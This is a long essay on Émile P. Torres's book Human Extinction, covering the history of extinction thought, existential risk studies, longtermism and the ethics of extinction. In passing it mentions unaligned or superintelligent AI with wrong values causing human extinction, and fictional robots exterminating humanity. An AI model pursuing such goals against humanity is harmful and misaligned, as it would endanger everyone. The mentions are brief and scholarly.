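# Émile P. Torres's Human Extinction: its history of extinction thought and its critique of existential risk studies

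## How Torres came to write the book, 2016 to 2023

*Human Extinction* (2024), by the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres, is a 542-page study of how people in the West came to think that humanity could die out, and whether that would be bad. In Part 1, the history, Torres argues that Christianity long kept the idea of extinction out of Western thought, and that the idea returned as religion lost ground. In Part 2, Torres classifies and evaluates philosophers' answers to the ethical question. They (Torres uses they/them pronouns) also criticize a view common among researchers of catastrophic risk, that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of an enormous future. AI has made the ethical question a practical one. In a 2025 paper on artificial superintelligence, Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one-in-ten chance that "unaligned" AI causes an existential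 catastrophe within a hundred years, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95 percent for outright annihilation. How much people should give up to lower such a chance depends partly on what they think extinction would destroy. Torres also thinks the ideas behind the view they criticize influence the AI industry. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) describes a forthcoming encyclopedia entry in which Torres links a wider family of such ideas to all the leading AI companies.

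Torres wrote the book as a critic of a field in which they had worked for about ten years.

### Inside the field

Torres came to the subject through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance humans radically, perhaps into a new posthuman species. Torres encountered the idea in the mid-2000s and at first rejected it; the second paper they ever published was a critique. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town* (2023), they told the writer R. U. Sirius that they changed their mind because they thought the technologies were coming anyway. Opposition seemed futile, so one might as well join the transhumanists and help the project go well. This is a rather weak argument for a moral view, since it shows at most that resistance is useless and leaves open whether the result would be good.

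Transhumanism also shaped the central concept of existential risk studies, the research field that defines existential risks, estimates them and looks for ways to reduce them. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by S. J. Beard and Torres (2024), dates the field's start to that paper.

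The second half of Bostrom's definition is unusual because it includes outcomes in which nobody need die, such as a civilization that lives on in comfort but stops developing too early. It also covers a civilization that collapses and never recovers. Bostrom sorted the outcomes into "bangs" (intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly), "crunches" (humans survive but never become posthuman), "shrieks" (posthumanity arrives in a narrow and disappointing form) and "whimpers" (a posthuman civilization gradually loses whatever was worth valuing). In the interview with Sirius, Torres later interpreted the concept as reversing an older order of concern. Writers in the nuclear age had sometimes mentioned the lost future, but they mainly feared that everyone alive would be killed. In this reading, the lost potential came first after 2002, and the deaths of billions became the smaller part of the harm.

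Torres's first book on the subject, *The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us About the Apocalypse* (2016), took this literature to general readers. Torres published it and its successor under the name Phil Torres. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Torres was an affiliate scholar, announced it in *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016) as the first non-academic book by a scholar to explore all the most pressing existential risks. That claim can hold only if read narrowly, because Isaac Asimov, a biochemistry professor as well as a novelist, published a popular survey of possible catastrophes in 1979, and the cosmologist Martin Rees published another in 2003.

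*The End* stood out for pairing secular risks with religious ideas of the end. Mountain Beltway's *The End, by Phil Torres* (2019), a review by a geology teacher, describes a book with one part on each. The secular risks range from a nuclear attack by terrorists to the heat death of the universe. According to Foreword Reviews' *The End*, Torres also examined Christian, Muslim and Jewish groups that try to bring about an apocalypse, especially the Islamic State and Al-Qaeda.

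Torres returned to the question of who would use a world-ending technology in *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017), an introduction to existential risks for students and new researchers. The book focuses on "agential risk", the risk from any agent who could cause an existential catastrophe, on purpose or by mistake, given powerful enough technology. Torres argued that researchers should study these agents as closely as the technologies, because a dangerous technology does no harm until an agent uses it. They listed five types of agent: apocalyptic terrorists, ecoterrorists and neo-Luddites, "idiosyncratic" actors, superintelligent machines with the wrong values, and "omnicidal moral actors", who would kill everyone for ethical reasons. Torres was thus treating certain views about the ethics of extinction as a security problem, and would later examine such views as philosophy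 in *Human Extinction*.

Umbrello (2018), in *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, praised the book as current and timely. His one specific complaint was that Torres used "posthuman" without separating its transhumanist sense from a nearly opposite one in critical theory. Umbrello worked at the institute that had announced *The End*, so his praise is weaker evidence of Torres's standing than an outsider's would be. But Rees wrote the foreword to the book Umbrello reviewed, and Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* records that Torres was a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for several months in 2019 and gave talks at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford.

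### Three waves

Torres and Beard, a fellow researcher, wrote a history of existential risk studies that first appeared in 2020 as *Ripples on the great sea of life*. The title comes from Bostrom, who had written that even the worst wars and epidemics were mere ripples compared with the long-term fate of the species. *Ripples* divides the field into three "waves" according to their definitions, values, ways of classifying risks, and methods.

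Bostrom's 2002 paper began the first wave of existential risk studies, which drew its values from transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that most increases the sum of well-being in the universe. On this view, adding happy people improves the world just as making existing people happier does, so it matters how many people there could be. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that number for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it has 10¹³ stars and each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there per century. Computers built from whole planets, running simulated minds, would raise the number to about 10³⁸.

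First-wave researchers sorted dangers by cause and looked for points at which to stop a trigger from leading to disaster. They were also fond of the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at greatest length. If you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, and about 100 billion have lived so far, your chance of being among those first 100 billion is one in two with a final total of 200 billion, but one in a thousand with a total of 100 trillion. Your early position would therefore be evidence for the smaller total, and so for an earlier end. Beard and Torres remark that people in the field widely accept this kind of reasoning, while outsiders tend to doubt it.

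The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. In Population Balance's *Highway to Hell*, Torres traces the movement to around 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Ord and William MacAskill set up its first organization, Giving What We Can. Its members drew on Peter Singer's argument that most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a nearby pond, and that a child dying far away should count for no less. Effective altruists so began with global poverty and tropical disease, choosing causes by how important, tractable and neglected each was.

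This reasoning leads easily to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the most important one. *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (Robinson, 2023), an interview with Torres, describes it as Singer's question applied to time: why care less about a child born a million years from now? If most people who will ever live are still to come, someone who wants to help as many as possible should attend to them first, and preventing extinction is the most obvious way to do so. Torres distinguishes this view from long-term thinking in general, which they would like to see more of. They object to the further claim that any future life that could exist and would be better than miserable should exist.

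Effective altruism also brought money, which supported existing institutes and helped found new ones. Beard and Torres estimate that a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

Researchers in the third wave care less about single triggers and more about systems. A small shock can bring down a fragile society, so they study what makes humanity vulnerable and exposed as well as what might strike it. Their ethical views are more varied, and many simply use plain terms such as "human extinction" or "civilization collapse". Beard and Torres give a prominent place to the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, who complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, to slow and untidy ones like soil erosion or the loss of species. Kuhlemann also held that an existential catastrophe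 would be bad because it would harm the people alive at the time, not because of the value lost afterwards. On that view, a disaster that kills everyone is not much worse than one that kills almost everyone.

Beard and Torres are participants in the history they tell. They place themselves in the third wave and include agential risk in the work they describe there. They say that the waves are not schools or social groups, that many scholars have moved between them, and that the later waves did not replace the earlier ones. Their treatment of longtermism is restrained. They write that most people do not share the first wave's goals or the second wave's impersonal ethics, and that this has limited the field's appeal, but they expressly decline to call most effective altruists' views wrong. They do challenge the old assumption that humanity cannot stop itself from developing dangerous technologies.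 This assumption is very close to Torres's own reason for becoming a transhumanist.

### Leaving longtermism

By then Torres had publicly broken with longtermism, writing on social media a few days before Christmas 2019 that its wide acceptance would end in catastrophe. The fullest account of this change is a 2023 Truthdig essay, *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, in which Torres says they had been a "true believer" for roughly a decade and had published dozens of articles defending longtermism. The account is retrospective and was written during a bitter quarrel, but its outline is not in dispute. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an attack on Torres's later work, also describes a longtermist philosopher who became convinced that the ideology was deeply harmful.

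Torres's doubts began in 2018 with *Here Be Dragons*, a book by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who was broadly sympathetic to longtermism but uneasy about one of Bostrom's calculations. Bostrom reckoned that if there is a 1 percent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, reducing existential risk by as little as 10⁻¹⁸ of a percentage point does as much good as saving 10²⁰ people. (Multiplied out, the figures give an expected 10³⁰ lives.) Häggström asked what a politician who took this literally might do. In his example, the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is, and the president must decide whether to destroy Germany.

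If only people now alive count, the attack is plainly unjustified. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people equals 8,000 expected lives, and the attack would kill some 80 million Germans. Adding 10⁵⁰ future lives to the calculation makes the attack seem justified. Torres was alarmed that a utilitarian could justify almost anything that made a nearly infinite benefit slightly more likely, and concluded that longtermism was bad philosophy and, taken literally, dangerous.

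A longtermist can answer that some acts are off limits whatever they would achieve. MacAskill draws such a line in discussing careers. He has argued that it can be right to take a job at a harmful company and give the salary away, since someone less generous would otherwise take the job, but he does not extend this to working as a concentration camp guard. Torres replied, in the interview with Robinson, that the distinction is poorly motivated because the same reasoning applies to both jobs. That objection has some force against MacAskill's line, but it does not show that no line could be drawn.

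Climate change was another source of friction. Torres recalls telling colleagues in the field, years earlier, that they underrated it, and being told that advanced AI would solve it. Climate change does look like a smaller problem on a cosmic scale, because its effects may last 10,000 years, which is longer than civilization has existed but very short compared with the futures that longtermists have in mind.

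Robinson asked which premise of longtermism is false, since someone who accepts its premises will not be moved by its ugly consequences. Torres first answered that nobody can foresee the world in a thousand years, so people should work on problems they understand. This counts against detailed plans for the far future, but much less against trying to prevent extinction, because we can know that extinction would prevent future people from existing without knowing what they would have been like. Torres's second, more fundamental answer was that total utilitarians treat people as containers for well-being, so that a happy person who is never born counts as a loss in the same way as a happy person who dies. Torres finds this very implausible, and without it the argument from huge numbers of future people loses its force. But rejecting it requires another account of what would be bad about extinction,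 which Torres spends much of Part 2 developing.

### The thesis and the book

In 2020 Torres began a doctorate in philosophy at Leibniz University Hannover. The book grew out of the thesis, which had the same title. In 2021, while working on the thesis, Torres also published long essays against longtermism. Routledge published *Human Extinction* in hardback on July 14, 2023, with a copyright date of 2024. A paperback followed in 2025 and an audiobook in 2026.

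The book opens with the chapter "An Apocalypse Without Kingdom". Part 1, "Existential Moods", then has five chapters: "Beginnings of 'The End'", "'Till Entropy Death Do Us Part", "The Invention of Omnicide", "Nature Wants to Kill Us" and "The Perfection of Evil". Torres uses "existential mood" to mean a period's shared outlook on whether, how and how soon humanity could die out, and distinguishes five such moods. Part 2, "Existential Ethics", is named after Torres's term for the study of whether extinction would be good or bad, right or wrong. It first defines extinction in "What Is Human Extinction?", then continues in roughly chronological order through "Early Ruminations", "Ethical Innovations of the Postwar Era", "Astronomical Value and the Harm of Existence" and "Recent Developments", and ends with "Looking Forward to the Future".

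Sirius, who had edited a transhumanist magazine, told Torres that when the book reached transhumanism, it was as if science and geology had suddenly turned into science fiction. Rees, who had written the foreword to the 2017 textbook, also endorsed *Human Extinction*, commending its "comprehensive survey and critique" of modern thinking about extinction.

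## How human extinction became thinkable: the book's history and its rivals

According to Torres, nearly everyone in the West two centuries ago would have called human extinction impossible. Part 1 of *Human Extinction* explains how it became a familiar fear. It argues that people need both a worldview that allows humanity to end and a kill mechanism (a way every human could die) that scientists find credible. Torres's Salon article *We're all gonna die!*, which summarizes the history for general readers, uses unicorns to show why the worldview alone is not enough. No law of biology rules out horses with horns, yet nobody expects to find one. Likewise, a person may think that nothing guarantees humanity's survival and still see no way for it to end.

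In that essay Torres counts four ruptures in Western thinking, which separate the book's five existential moods. The five chapters in the book's Part 1 seem to follow the moods in order.

### From indestructible to doomed

In the first mood, which lasted from the ancient Greeks to the middle of the nineteenth century, people believed humanity was indestructible, though some thought it could die out temporarily and always return. The Greek thinker Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew that people had found marine fossils on Malta and Paros, and he inferred that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases. He believed that each wet phase destroys all human life, that humans reappear when the land dries out, and that this cycle had already repeated infinitely many times and would continue forever. Empedocles and the Stoics held similar views. Torres calls a temporary disappearance of this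 kind weak extinction and a permanent one strong extinction.

Two later beliefs made even weak extinction hard to imagine. One was the Great Chain of Being, a ranking of everything that exists, from God down through angels, humans and animals to minerals. Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that people took the chain's eternal completeness to reflect God's perfection, so no species, including humans, could ever die out. The idea was highly influential from early in the first millennium until the early 1800s, when the French naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited it.

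The other belief was Christianity, which had spread widely through the Roman Empire by the fourth or fifth century. In Salon, Torres gives two reasons why believers could not conceive of extinction. They believed that each human is immortal, so humanity, which is just the sum of all humans, must be immortal too. They also believed that humans are essential to God's plan, because divine justice requires people for God to reward and punish. The Christian apocalypse ends the present world, but people live through it and go on to heaven or hell.

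The argument from immortality works only if a soul in heaven still counts as part of humanity. A Christian could accept that one day nobody would be left alive on Earth and still deny that humanity would be extinct. This makes the history harder to date, because a writer who describes an empty Earth may not mean strong extinction.

The second mood began in the nineteenth century, when Christianity lost influence among many educated people. In the 1850s, physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics and concluded that the Sun would burn out, the Earth would freeze, and the universe would run down to a lifeless equilibrium, the "heat death". H. G. Wells brought the idea to a wide public in *The Time Machine* (1895), whose hero travels to a cold, dark and empty Earth. The philosopher Bertrand Russell lamented that all the achievements of human genius would perish with the solar system.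 Within a few decades, extinction came to seem inevitable rather than impossible, though scientists put it tens of millions of years away.

They now put it many trillions of years away. A kill mechanism in Torres's sense does not have to be right in every detail, as long as scientists accept it. For Torres, this acceptance separates the second law from earlier scenarios of worldwide disaster. In a story by Edgar Allan Poe, for example, a passing comet strips the nitrogen from the atmosphere, and the remaining oxygen feeds a fire that burns up the planet. Others worried about sunspots, a falling Moon, worldwide floods or global pandemics. Torres says that these ideas had little or no evidence and that few people took them seriously.

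### Bombs, then asteroids

The atomic bombing of Japan in 1945 did not start the third mood. Most people, Torres writes, thought of the bombs as bigger hammers that states could use to smash each other's cities while humanity survived. Tyler Austin Harper's *Elites Against Extinction* (2021) recounts a speech that fits this picture. Not long after Hiroshima, the biologist Julian Huxley told some 18,000 people at Madison Square Garden that a few hundred atomic bombs might melt the polar ice and give the world a more pleasant climate.

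The change came with the hydrogen bomb, and in particular with Castle Bravo, an American test in the Marshall Islands in 1954. The explosion was 2.5 times as powerful as expected, and people detected its radioactive particles in North America, India, Europe and Australia. If one bomb could spread radioactivity that far, a war fought with many of them might poison the whole planet. The new kill mechanism was therefore fallout, which reaches people whom no blast would touch. (Torres also compares the largest hydrogen bomb to Mount Everest and the Hiroshima bomb to an object just under nine feet tall, but the Soviet Union tested that weapon only in 1961, so its size cannot explain what people feared in 1954.)

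On December 23, 1954, Russell warned a radio audience of about eight million that a war with many hydrogen bombs would mean "universal death". Albert Einstein and other physicists gave similar warnings the next year. In 1956 the German philosopher Günther Anders, who also wrote on the ethics of extinction, said humanity had become "killable". In 1959 the theater critic Kenneth Tynan coined the word "omnicide" for the murder of everyone. In 1961 President Kennedy told the United Nations that everyone on Earth must contemplate the day when the planet might no longer be habitable.

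These examples support Torres's date, but they are hard to reconcile with the first of the two conditions. Torres says that secularization spread from the educated classes to the general public in the 1960s, but also that the fear of self-extinction was everywhere after Castle Bravo. If both claims are right, many of the people who felt that fear must have been believing Christians, as Kennedy, a Catholic, was. Perhaps Christianity was a weaker barrier to the idea of extinction than Torres suggests, or perhaps believers could dread the death of everyone on Earth without thinking of it as the end of humanity. The second explanation would preserve the claim about Christian doctrine, but it would also mean that people did not need to lose their religion to be afraid.

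More human-made dangers joined fallout over the following decades. Rachel Carson warned that insecticides such as DDT could make the Earth unfit for life, and other writers worried about overpopulation, genetically modified pathogens, damage to the ozone layer, advanced nanotechnology and "ultra-intelligent" machines. Nuclear winter, in which soot from a nuclear war blocks sunlight, became a concern in the 1980s.

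Around the time the second law was discovered, scientists had also come to believe that floods, earthquakes and eruptions only ever affect a limited region, so nature seemed safe. This remained the orthodox view for well over a century, and the fourth mood began when it ended. In 1980 a team of researchers proposed that a giant asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Their evidence was a thin layer of iridium, an element that is rare in the Earth's crust, at sites around the world. Many paleontologists rejected this "Alvarez hypothesis" and asked where the crater was. About ten years later a graduate student identified one of the right age, buried near Chicxulub on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and most of the doubters accepted the hypothesis. A similar impact could happen again, and in 1993 the NASA scientist David Morrison wrote that a large comet might appear at any time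 and hit Earth with enough force that it could end humanity.

The change in scientists' opinion about impacts is the best case for Torres's second condition. People had imagined comets striking the Earth long before 1980, and scientists had set the idea aside. Their opinion changed with the evidence, although the scenario stayed much the same.

The fifth and current mood is the belief that the twenty-first century will be even more dangerous than the twentieth. Much of today's dread concerns climate change and artificial general intelligence, which few people worried about 20 or 30 years ago. Torres cites one survey in which four in ten Americans saw a 50 percent chance that climate change would wipe out humanity, and another in which 55 percent were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the human race. They also cite Toby Ord, who puts the danger at about the odds of Russian roulette,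 though his estimate covers all existential catastrophes, not just extinction.

In Salon, Torres describes this last rupture as a growing conviction that worse dangers are coming, and names no single event or discovery that produced it, comparable to the Castle Bravo test or the discovery of the Chicxulub crater. The fifth mood thus depends less than the others on an established kill mechanism, and more on the expectation that new ones will emerge. If that expectation is enough to define a mood, earlier generations who had it should count as well.

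### Did the Enlightenment get there first?

Timothy Sweet reviewed Torres's book in *History: Reviews of New Books* in May 2024. The most direct test of its dates, though, comes from two scholars who have told the story differently. One is Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas whose own book, *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction*, appeared in 2020. In an interview with the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter, he argues that the discovery belongs to the Enlightenment, and he divides the history into four phases:

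- "indestructible value", up to the 1600s, when people could not conceive of a world without human minds
- "cosmic nonchalance", from the 1600s to the 1800s, when they accepted that planets could perish but expected humans to reappear elsewhere
- "cosmic loneliness", from the 1800s to 1950, when they came to suspect that most of the universe is lifeless
- "astronomical value", since 1950, when they began to see how much might depend on humanity's survival

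Moynihan and Torres agree on a good deal. Both set aside the ancient cycles and the Christian apocalypse, which Moynihan calls "false friends" of the modern idea of extinction because they resemble it only on the surface. They disagree about what stood in the way of that idea. Moynihan thinks the main obstacle was the principle of plenitude, a belief older than Christianity that every real possibility is realized sooner or later. On this view, humans who vanish must return at some other time or place because humans are possible, so nothing of value can be lost for good and there is nothing to worry about.

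Moynihan's appeal to plenitude explains why the Greeks believed only in weak extinction. Torres's emphasis on religion does not, because the Greeks had no Christian doctrine to prevent them from believing in the strong kind. Plenitude also explains Moynihan's second phase. In an essay for the magazine *Tank*, Moynihan quotes the French writer Bernard Fontenelle, who held in 1686 that new stars replace those that disappear and that no species can truly die out. Many naturalists of the period argued that a species lost on one planet would arise again on another, so even the destruction of the Earth would be a temporary setback for humanity. This is a form of weak extinction in which the species returns on another planet instead of later on the same one. Fontenelle and these naturalists were writing in Christian Europe, in centuries when, according to Torres, Christianity had made even weak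 extinction virtually unthinkable.

Some Christian thinkers may even have helped to remove the obstacle. In *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, Moynihan points to late medieval Christian and Islamic theologians who wanted to exalt God's power. They argued that he could have made nature quite differently and that nature did not have to follow a rational order. Moynihan thinks this unintentionally made human reason look precarious, since nothing in such a universe guarantees it a place.

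Moynihan says that by the 1770s people were using probability theory to calculate the chance of a comet striking the Earth, and some proposed ways of deflecting one. Immanuel Kant worried that a catastrophe might push the human species aside before it had made much progress. In 1795 the Marquis de Sade wrote that the total extinction of humanity would change nothing in nature, and a few years later, in *Juliette*, that nothing would be more desirable. Moynihan calls this the earliest statement of its kind. Sade appealed to the naturalist Buffon, who counted several species already lost, which suggests that belief in the Great Chain of Being was weakening before Cuvier ended it. In Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, a plague leaves a single survivor. Harper (2024), in the *New York Times* essay *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, mentions a surge of talk about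 extinction in early nineteenth-century England, which he attributes to new theories in geology and paleontology.

Torres could give the same reply here as to Poe, that imagining a disaster is different from having a mechanism that scientists widely accept. This works fairly well against Shelley, because plague was a real danger but nobody had evidence that one could kill everybody. Sade is an odder case, because his argument needs no scientific discovery. He praised sex that produces no children, and people have always known that a species that stopped having children would end. He had dropped the belief that humanity must continue, so Torres could count him as an early example of what happens when the worldview changes, and add that nobody expected the whole species to follow his advice.

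The comet calculations are harder to dismiss. They applied the best mathematics of their time to a physical danger, and it is unfair to call them hand-waving. But Moynihan himself says that such work remained "parlour speculation" about something remote. He also grants that extinction became a matter of policy only with the hydrogen bomb, which he places in the Second World War, though the first full test came in 1952. He and Torres therefore more or less agree on when extinction began to frighten large numbers of people. Moynihan has shown that a number of educated Europeans understood permanent extinction well before 1850, so "rarely believed" would describe the late eighteenth century better than "unthinkable".

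Harper proposes Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) as another turning point. In his review of Moynihan's book, which he faults mainly for leaving out eugenics, he writes that no text did more in the nineteenth century to change English-speaking readers' ideas about human extinction. Darwin made extinction an ordinary process in which species die out through small changes over long periods, and a danger of that kind can be foreseen and perhaps prevented. Moynihan reads the effect of evolutionary theory almost the opposite way. Many Victorians, Darwin included, took it to promise progress, so they expected any successors to humanity to be an improvement and feared degeneration more than extinction.

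Both reactions could easily have coexisted, but they weaken the claim that physics caused the second mood, since Darwin and the second law reached the public within a few years of each other and are hard to separate as causes. A Darwinian could hope that humanity would adapt, but the second law added certainty, because no adaptation would help in a universe without usable energy.

### The panic of the 1920s

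Harper's newer essay is a more serious challenge to Torres's dates, because Torres explicitly says that almost no one worried about near-term self-extinction before Castle Bravo. Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, describes an earlier decade in which many prominent people did. In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote in an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" that humanity now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". Wells, whose earlier fiction had dealt with the heat death, predicted that new wars would lead to complete extinction or something not much better. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention would save them from annihilation.

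Some writers also feared machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers called robots exterminate humanity. The detective novelist R. Austin Freeman argued in a 1921 treatise that dependence on technology was leading the species toward decay and perhaps annihilation.

Torres can again answer that there was no accepted mechanism, and the wording of several of these warnings supports this. Haldane's sentence begins with "if", and Churchill asked whether someone might one day find a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a block of buildings. Moynihan, too, says that many intellectuals and politicians after the First World War came to fear that humanity would destroy itself, but that no existing technology could have done it. This answer successfully defends 1954 as the date when self-extinction became scientifically credible, but not the statement that almost no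 one worried before then, since Churchill, at least, wrote as if the tools already existed.

It is less clear how far the worry spread beyond such people. Harper says that it gripped the public, but nearly all the people he cites are famous writers, scientists and politicians, and he suggests that extinction panics occur largely among elites. Torres's evidence for the second and third moods is similar. Eight million people heard Russell, but not all of them necessarily believed him.

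Torres is also inconsistent. They discount the fears of the 1920s because the weapons and machines did not exist, yet include advanced nanotechnology and "ultra-intelligent" machines among the fears of the Cold War, when those did not exist either. The fifth mood depends even more on future developments. In 1924 the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller wrote that the best prophets of his day feared we were "getting to know too much" and would use the knowledge to commit suicide, which is very close to the fifth mood's idea that the worst is yet to come. Torres could reply that far more people hold this idea today. The surveys they cite support the idea's popularity now, but no one ran such surveys in the 1920s. The reply also concerns how many people were afraid, which is a different test from whether scientists accepted a mechanism.

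Harper and Torres also disagree about how fear of extinction has changed over time. In Torres's account, each rupture adds a danger to those already known, and the sense of vulnerability grows. Harper thinks that extinction panics flare up during rapid change and then die down. Less than a year after Churchill's essay, for instance, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons, and armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War. Harper and Torres may both be right, since a belief can persist after the initial fear fades. After 1993 few scientists doubted that an asteroid could strike, but people came to worry about it less than they had when the first headlines appeared. Torres's use of the word "mood" blurs this difference between belief and fear, because Torres defines a mood by what people believe but also asks *Salon*'s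 readers whether they can feel the current one.

Each of the three also draws a moral from the history. Torres tells it as a series of traumas. Moynihan tells it as humanity's coming of age, in which people learn that value depends on them and that they have a duty to protect it. He worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wanted his book to introduce more people to longtermism, and he says openly that he regards history as an argument for acting in the present. Harper wants his readers to take the dangers seriously without deciding that they are doomed.

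All of these accounts are about the West, as Torres says plainly. A history in which Christianity is a main obstacle to the idea of extinction cannot simply be applied to places where most people were never Christian, but those places would be a good test of it. If Christian doctrine kept people from thinking that humanity could end, the idea should have met less resistance elsewhere, unless some other belief, such as a faith in endless cycles, had the same effect. Harper gives one example from outside Europe and America. When *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1923, its ending so convinced the biology professor Makoto Nishimura that he set out to build benevolent robots, hoping to save the human species from hostile ones.

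## When would extinction be bad? The book's ethics and its reviewers

Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe that killed all humans would be terrible, because it would cause enormous suffering and cut billions of lives short. Torres called this the "default view" in the book and has since renamed it the "consensus view". People agree much less about whether extinction would be bad in any other way, which is the subject of Part 2 of *Human Extinction*.

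Torres separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Someone may fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, and someone else may mind both. The distinction matters most when the process does no harm. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity could disappear in about 120 years without anyone dying early. If the last generations did not suffer for it, only someone who finds something bad about Being Extinct would have a reason to object.

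Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the possible answers into three positions, using the book's framework and an elaboration of it in an article for the journal *Synthese*. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct is bad. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is a source of badness too, for example because future people never get to live. Pro-extinctionists believe that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them condemn mass killing as firmly as anyone else. ("Humanity" here means our own species, although some philosophers also count any successors we might create.)

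### The last 1 percent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills 100 percent. He asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. Most people choose the former, as Torres notes, probably because they think of the immediate deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents anyone from living afterwards.

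Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph of a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week, its badness rising with every death. An equivalence theorist thinks the badness levels off when the last person dies, since nobody remains to suffer. A further-loss theorist thinks it jumps at that moment, by an amount that depends on what the future would have been worth. On Torres's graph, the jump might be a few inches for a moderate loss, and thousands of feet or even miles for one as large as Parfit had in mind. A pro-extinctionist thinks the badness falls, because human suffering has ended, though that doesn't necessarily make the outcome good. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, for example, describes an empty world as the best possible one but declines to call it good.

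Even with the plateau, an equivalence theorist counts every one of the last deaths. With eight billion people alive, the last 1 percent is another 80 million deaths. In *La dictadura del futuro*, a 2026 article in Spanish about the book, Mantella says Torres thinks the loss is the same whether 90 or 100 percent of humanity dies. That overlooks the 800 million additional deaths in the second case. Torres claims only that the last deaths do not differ in kind from the earlier ones.

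Even so, the claim has practical consequences. In AMA Journal of Ethics' *Author Interview* (2025), Torres says that because they see no sudden jump in badness when a catastrophe's death toll reaches 100 percent, they would not strongly prioritize preventing extinction over dealing with global poverty, climate change or factory farming.

### Sagan's 500 trillion

How much the badness jumps depends on what the future would have contained. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan made what Torres believes was the first estimate of how many people might live in the future. He assumed that humanity would last another 10 million years, with a stable population and an average lifespan of 100 years. About 5 billion people would then live in each century, for a total of 500 trillion over 100,000 centuries.

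If a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation when only people alive today count, as in Häggström's example. Including Sagan's future people adds 500 million, more than 60,000 times as many. Longtermists who include simulated minds put the number of future lives as high as 10⁵⁸, but Sagan's number is already large enough for future people to far outweigh those alive today.

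The figure of 500 million rests on the generous assumption that humanity will be safe for 10 million years if it survives this one danger. If every later century carried a 1 percent chance of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about 100 more centuries, and the project would be worth about 500,000 future lives. That is a thousandth of the original figure but still about 60 times the number of present lives, so the disagreement remains even with a more cautious forecast.

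The moral premises matter more, and different groups reject different ones. Equivalence theorists deny that a good life that never begins is a loss. Many pro-extinctionists deny that future lives would be good on the whole. Some further-loss theorists agree that Being Extinct would be a loss but don't think it can be measured by adding up happy people.

The adding up comes from the Total View, the part of total utilitarianism that ranks outcomes by the sum of value in them. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw its implication for extinction. He found nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children.

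The Total View also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which Torres illustrates with two worlds. In one, a billion people each have a well-being of 100, for a total of 100 billion. In the other, a trillion people each have a well-being of 1, so their lives are barely worth living, but the total is a trillion. The second world is better on the Total View, though few people would choose it.

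This is a serious problem for the view, but does not refute it on its own. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, point out that every theory of population has some objectionable implication. The paper contains some of the best replies to the equivalence view, even though Beard co-wrote Torres's history of the field and Torres helped proofread the paper.

### Can never existing harm anyone?

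Equivalence theorists do not need the repugnant conclusion, because they can argue more directly that nobody is there to suffer from never having existed. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this kind of "person-affecting" utilitarianism in 1967. He saw nothing bad about people voluntarily having no children, even if humanity ended as a result, and concluded that we have no duty to keep the species going.

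Elizabeth Finneron-Burns made a similar argument in 2017, starting from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle only because of how it would affect them, and someone we never create has no interests to harm. Extinction can therefore be wrong because it causes pain, early death or psychological trauma, but not because it prevents people from being born.

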